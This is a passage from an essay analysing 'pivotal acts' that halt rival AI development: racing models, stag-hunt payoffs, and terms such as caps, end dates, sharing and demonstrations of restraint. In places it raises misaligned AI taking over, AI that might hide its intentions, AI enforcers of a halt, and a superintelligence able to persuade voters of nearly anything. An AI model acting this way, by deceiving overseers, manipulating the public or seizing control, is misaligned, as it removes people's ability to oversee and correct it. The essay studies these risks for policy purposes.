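| Everyone's | 39% | 67% | 83% |

A planned halt affects *e* because it changes how much the losing teams get. If the winner is expected to share what its AI produces, a losing team might still get 80% of what the winner gets, so *e* is 0.2. If the winner will halt everyone else and keep most of the benefits, a losing team might get 50% of what the winner gets, or nothing. When no team knows how skilled anyone is, the drop from 80% to 50% raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%.

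How the gains are distributed after a halt therefore matters even to somebody who cares only about extinction, because a freeze that is worse for the losers gives them a stronger reason to take risks before it begins. If *e* were above 1, teams would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues leave this case out, but it would apply to a team that expected life under its rival's freeze to be worse than death.

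Knowledge about skill also makes the race riskier. In the table, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. This complicates a joint freeze, because the inspections that make an agreement possible may also reveal who is ahead. If the agreement then collapsed, the teams would resume the race knowing more about their competitors.

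The exact percentages don't mean much because the teams in the model choose their precautions once, all dislike each other equally, and can't make agreements. But Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity always reduces the risk, and they suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. A believable promise to share the benefits of a halt should also reduce the risk by lowering enmity.

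#### Good actors who don't race each other

One commenter on Critch's first post thought that well-meaning developers have no reason to race each other, because each should be equally happy for any other good person to perform the pivotal act. The commenter also thought that bad people will seize power if they can, whatever others think of pivotal acts, so a norm against pivotal acts would restrain only the people everyone should want to succeed.

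In the model, this means that enmity (*e*) is 0 among good actors, so they take every precaution. But each team has to believe that the others are good as well as being good itself. Two governments could both sincerely want to save the world and still expect each other to impose their own religion or economic system afterwards. The companies that agreed with Amodei about slowing down in September 2026 were still competing with him.

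The commenter was more worried that a team might act before it was sure its AI was aligned, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to judge this badly. There is at least one reason, which is that a team could lose everything to a rival if it waits when it should have acted, and it will have spent years thinking of itself as the group that has to act first. The people most likely to judge the risk fairly are those who wouldn't mind if somebody else acted instead.

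### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams are already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether countries should race at all, even if they care only about their own interests. They begin with the view of people who favour racing, who see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. On this view, both countries would be better off if neither raced than if both did, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

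They then change the payoffs in three steps. The table shows what one country gets at each stage.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view that favours racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

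The first change reflects five dangers: misaligned AI could take over, its owners could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war to stop them, a series of disruptions could wear society down until it collapsed, and people could gradually hand over control to AI that obeyed them. Solving alignment removes only the first. A halt before anyone has AGI could postpone all five, but an executor with a general AI can still misuse it, and rivals could start a war while the executor prepares to act.

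The second change reflects doubts about whether the first country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, which might require a very large lead. If AI improves in small steps, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals could also steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. The same doubt applies to a pivotal act, because a lead too small to dominate rivals is probably also too small to halt them. A freeze imposed by force may therefore never be possible.

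With the final payoffs, racing is no longer always best. If the other country holds back, a country gets 5 by doing the same and 3 by racing; if the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. If we take the numbers literally, a country should hold back when it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will too. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, and nobody has measured how good cooperation would be.

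They also argue that a country can start the race it fears, because preparing to win convinces its rival to do the same. In 2025 they thought no real AGI race had begun, since governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many leading models were free to download. They think an opponent is never certain to race, and they do not say whether a country should race if its opponent were.

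This undermines the claim that the only choice is between a freeze and a race, but the prospect of a pivotal act could bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country believes that winning would let it halt everyone else and keep its own AI, and that this would be worth 6 rather than 3. It would then do better by racing even if it trusted its rival completely, because it could get only 5 by cooperating. Its rival can make the same calculation. If the winner had to give up its AI or share most of what it produced, winning might be worth less than 5 again, and both countries would have a reason to hold back.

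## What could offset the advantage

Several writers have proposed terms that would reduce what an executor gains from a halt, though usually to make the halt safer or more legitimate rather than fairer. Most of these terms weaken only one premise of the distributive argument, and nearly all make the halt harder to enforce.

### Passing on the big decisions

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, largely agrees with an objection he kept hearing, that a small group shouldn't get so much control over the future (*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares, 2022). He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration but doesn't expect one, so he thinks whoever can prevent the catastrophe will have to do it. He says they should then pass the larger questions to "some healthy process that allows for moral growth", rather than lock in their own values or even those of everyone alive today.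 If the Romans had locked in their values 2,000 years ago, people would presumably still own slaves.

This is a promise not to shape the future, but the distributive objection is about who profits in the meantime. An executor could keep the promise and still get very rich. Suppose it halts its rivals, runs the world's only advanced AI for 20 years, and then lets an assembly of all humanity decide everything important, without influencing what the assembly concludes. At the growth rates in the earlier example, an executor that began level with the rest of the world would by then be 3.7 times as rich, and the promise doesn't require it to give any of that back.

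Soares's advice could even prolong the executor's advantage. He wants people to end the immediate danger first and then take their time over any lasting decision. That is sensible if they are choosing values for the next million years, but every year they spend thinking is another year in which only the executor has advanced AI. He adds that the period of reflection should be no longer than necessary, and that it might be quite short if aligned AIs or uploaded humans (people running as computer simulations) did much of the thinking. But the executor would probably own the computers they ran on.

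Under the plan, the premise that the executor keeps its system holds until the handover. Delaying the handover wouldn't weaken the halt, because the executor would go on enforcing it. A quick handover would limit the executor's gains, but it might leave the enforcing system with people who can't agree how to use it. Soares expects committees to do this sort of job badly.

#### Whether researchers would behave this way

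Soares thinks that people who could align an AGI would probably also be willing to give up control of it, because both require unusual competence and good sense. As far as he knows, all the serious alignment researchers are trying to avoid imposing their own preferences on the future. They take it for granted that people are equal and that people in other countries matter, and they often say that if they do the job properly, it shouldn't matter who does it. He argues that a cynic would not have predicted these attitudes.

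That is some evidence, but it is about what researchers said in 2022, when none of them had an AGI and being generous meant giving up nothing. It also leaves out the executives, investors or generals who might overrule the researchers, since a company or a government would own the system. And it is mostly about values, but a researcher can be sincerely humble about ethics and still own a lot of shares in the company.

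Soares also guesses that it would make little or no difference whether an AI worked out what he would want after enough reflection or what humanity would want, because he would want humanity to choose. He may be right about himself, but a worse person could easily believe the same about themselves and so see no hurry to consult anyone else.

If governments could reach a worldwide agreement fast enough, nobody would have to act alone, and there would be no executor whose gains need limiting. One commenter replied that nobody had shown such an agreement to be infeasible. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968 and governments signed one in 1972, while the New START nuclear treaty took about two years. Another commenter expected AI to go from matching the best human scientists to far surpassing them in about a year, or five at most, which would leave little time to build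 new institutions.

### Giving up the system too

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* (2023), a post on LessWrong, argues that most people have reason to fear even an AI that does exactly what its makers want. It gives the example of a stranger who drags a short-sighted man into an alley, drugs him and corrects his eyesight. The man has a grievance even if the operation goes well. The post also imagines every person on Earth, armed and allowed to shoot, walking past somebody who is about to switch on a world-changing AI, and suggests that the inventor would probably not survive the first hundred people.

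The post concludes that rivals will accept going without AGI only "if no one else can have it either". For a pivotal act, this means the executor gives up its own advanced AI along with everyone else's. No other measure offsets the executor's advantage as directly, because that advantage depends on keeping the system. Giving up a system is easiest before it exists, which is one benefit of a treaty over a forcible halt. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to take effect before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research, so that even the leading countries would have no such system to surrender.

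Enforcement would be weaker without an advanced AI, because human inspectors would have to find forbidden projects, and people disagree about how small those projects could be. A commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that somebody could train an AGI for $5,000 to $10,000 with very good algorithms, or for $100,000 to $200,000 with more moderate improvements. If that is right, inspectors would have to watch small businesses and hobbyists as well as large data centres. Other people can't easily check the estimate, because the commenter wrote a report on it but didn't share it, thinking it would be too good a roadmap.

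In the comments, the post's author suggested a compromise in which an aligned AI spreads tiny guardian machines that disable any hostile AI and otherwise do nothing. The author thought this would be peaceful and unobtrusive. Such machines could police the halt better than human inspectors, provided they really were that limited. Another forum post, *How sure are we that a “pivotal act” is (can be) safer*, points out that an AI that stays to oversee what happens next will end up doing more than the original act.

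Even complete renunciation does nothing about the premise that technological change helps lagging parties rise, so the richest countries would keep that advantage.

### Sharing what the system produces

An executor could keep its AI and give away some of the proceeds. Herd hopes for this in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, and the nuclear powers made a similar promise about civilian reactors. The premises would all still hold and the executor would still have the only advanced AI, but everyone else would be less poor.

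The executor would have to give away a large share of its income to stay level with the others. In the earlier example, where its economy grows by 10% a year and the rest of the world's by 3%, equalising incomes would take 14% of the executor's income after 5 years, 24% after 10 and 37% after 20. This assumes that people spend the transfers without changing either growth rate. Rich countries now give well under 1% of their income in foreign aid.

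A fixed payment would soon be a very small share of the executor's income. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that even under the slowdown in Plan A, the world's output might double every year. If an executor with a $30 trillion economy promised $1 trillion a year, it would be giving away about 3% of its income at first, but only about 0.1% after five years of growth at that rate. Countries negotiating with an executor should therefore ask for a percentage of its income.

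Plan A includes a dividend for citizens, funded by the earnings from automation. The commentary *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* treats the dividend as essential, because voters will turn against the deal if they lose their jobs while a few companies take the profits. But this gives an executor a reason to share the gains only if it still needs voters' support.

The executor could share its knowledge as well as its income. Plan A would require developers to publish their research, so a company would gain less from taking reckless risks in secret. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes this as one of the plan's strong ideas. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that openness would help people identify frightening AI research and stop doing it. Shared knowledge is much harder to take back than a dividend, and it weakens the premise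 that rivals lose their chance of building advanced AI.

Publishing techniques would help those who obey the halt to catch up, but it would also endanger the halt by helping secret projects just as much. Two governments that inspect each other's data centres might accept this risk, but an executor that had stopped everyone else by force probably wouldn't, because it would be relying partly on its rivals' ignorance to enforce the halt. It could give away medicines with little risk to the halt, but it would keep all its power.

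### A cap with room to catch up

A cap on capability lets laggards advance until they reach the leader, as B and C did in the earlier example. It therefore most directly addresses the premise that a freeze stops lagging parties from rising. A cap helps them most if it is high enough to be worth reaching.

A cap on AI capability can let other developers catch up with each other, but it does much less to offset the advantage of the executor, the actor that carries out the pivotal act. If enforcing the cap takes a more capable AI than the cap allows, the executor has to be exempt, and everyone else remains behind it. The cap can bind everyone only if people can enforce it with permitted AI or with inspectors.

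A cap also lets more countries and companies get close to the dangerous level, which matters if the halt collapses. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, when losers get half of what the winner gets, the chance of disaster is zero with two teams and 60% with five. So if a cap let three more teams catch up with two leaders and then failed, the race that followed would be far more dangerous than the one the cap interrupted.

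A cap is safer when combined with a believable agreement to share, because the cap increases the number of actors who could race and sharing reduces what they would gain by winning.

### An end date

An end date attacks the assumption that the halt lasts, and it seems a cheap way to reassure everyone who is behind. But temporary bans often last longer than people planned. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett put the chance at 10% to 50% that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed date for lifting the restrictions. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, describes how this could happen:

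- Governments could pass an open-ended ban, as many have for human cloning.
- They could keep extending a short one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its reactors.
- They could set standards that are almost impossible to meet. It is legal to build nuclear power stations in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

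Some moratoriums end soon, as the one scientists adopted on recombinant DNA in 1974 did, but Barnett expects an AI pause to be extended by default. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI is safe, especially if it might be hiding its intentions, and he doubts that developers could do so within decades. Unused computing power would also build up, so ending the pause would look more dangerous the longer it lasted. People who like the pause for other reasons, such as protecting their jobs or the status quo, would campaign to keep it, and incumbents would presumably join them.

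It is hard to choose how a halt should end. A fixed end date protects actors who are behind, but the halt then ends whether or not anyone has solved alignment, and companies can spend its last year buying chips for the race that follows. If the halt ends only when developers can prove their AI safe, it protects everyone from a premature race but may keep the same countries ahead for generations. A commenter on the post *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* thought that small improvements in governance could justify a delay of six months, but that only a risk of catastrophic or irreversible harm could justify ten years.

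Barnett also thinks that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. Even if governments raised the cost of chips by 1,000%, ordinary hardware progress might cancel out the increase within about a decade. One commenter replied that people would sooner end the pause than accept a police state, so campaigning for a pause does little to make a police state more likely. That reply is good if the pause depends on people's consent, but much weaker if an executor has an AI that can enforce the halt without it.

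The executor's privileges could end before the halt does. Suppose the halt lasts 15 years, but the executor has to retire its general AI after two, when inspectors are ready to take over. At the earlier growth rates, its lead over the rest of the world would stop growing at about 14%, and laggards would be safe from a race for another 13 years. The halt would be somewhat less effective if the inspectors were worse than the AI at finding secret projects. It would also be hard to make any promise to give up power believable, since an actor that can stop everyone else's AI can probably ignore its own deadline.

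### Showing restraint

An executor might try to reassure others without giving anything up. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it had an AI that made this easy. They call such an attack "trampling". They want to prevent a frightened rival from starting a war before the United States has such an AI.

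There appear to be two main obstacles to offsetting the advantage. Penalties that seem large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The country's leaders may also be replaced, or power may change what they want.

The kind of penalty also matters. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by trampling a rival, and each side would lose 20 in a war to stop it now. A restrained government would gain nothing by trampling a rival.

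- If the government spends 10 on a gesture of goodwill, the money is gone whatever it does next. Both kinds of government would pay 10 to avoid a war, so the rival learns nothing.
- If it loses 30 only when it breaks its promise, an aggressive government still gains 70 by trampling.
- If it loses 100 or more when it breaks its promise, even an aggressive government has no reason to trample. The rival is safe without ever finding out which kind of government it faces.

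A bad reputation is unlikely to reduce the payoff by 100. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries can do little to a government that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and training AI to respect other countries' sovereignty.

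Other proposed measures are more speculative. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked, or that stop working inside certain borders. Or it could install a switch that cuts the power to its own military data centres if it strikes first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar automatic penalty, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

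The most reliable of these guarantees would also prevent a forcible halt. An AI that always refused to violate another country's sovereignty would refuse to disable that country's data centres. The designers would have to make an exception for stopping dangerous AI, and the executor would probably decide what counted as dangerous. Keeping the chips abroad would avoid this problem, but if the AI enforcing the halt ran on those chips, the host country could end the halt by switching them off.

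Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, because rivals won't be sure that the United States could trample them or would want to, and may expect to catch up before long. A forcible halt would remove both reassurances. The executor would just have disabled every rival project on Earth, and no one could catch up during the halt, so the executor's guarantees would have to last as long as the halt did.

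Restraint also leaves the executor with nearly all of its advantage. Patell and Guest suggest that a powerful United States might prefer to outgrow and out-innovate its adversaries instead of ruling them as a tyrant. Those adversaries would certainly prefer that too, but the distributive argument is that they will be outgrown.

### Telling people and switching off

The least intrusive proposal would use a superintelligence only to warn people. It comes from *What an aligned ASI that is about to foom should do*, a post by a member of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about the dangers of AI. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast.) The post argues that melting all the GPUs would require suppressing humanity forever, because people who didn't know why they had lost their chips would rebel and make more. It says the AI should instead demonstrate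 what it can do without harming anyone, explain the danger, and switch itself off. People would then decide for themselves whether to regulate.

If a company demonstrated a superintelligence and then gave it up, there would be no lasting enforcer and no retained system, so the company would gain very little beyond knowing how to build another one. But the demonstration might not produce a halt. Governments could conclude that they need a superintelligence before anyone else gets one. Even if they wanted to regulate, the company would have shown that superintelligence is possible, and its rivals might need only a few months to copy it.

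The plan also carries most of the risk of a forcible halt. Somebody has to build a superintelligence and align it well enough that it harms nobody and switches itself off. In reply to a comment, the post's author describes a pivotal act as the minimum that alignment has to achieve. A harmless demonstration may not be much easier than melting GPUs. It is also unclear what counts as informing people. A superintelligence could probably persuade most voters of nearly anything, so its designers would have to stop it from arguing as well as it could.

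If the demonstration worked and governments agreed to strict limits, the rich countries might still keep their lead, because agreed limits can freeze technology as thoroughly as force can. But poorer countries would have much more bargaining power than if an executor had already melted their chips. A government whose consent is necessary can ask for room below a cap, a share of the revenue or an earlier end date, and it can refuse to sign if it gets none of them.
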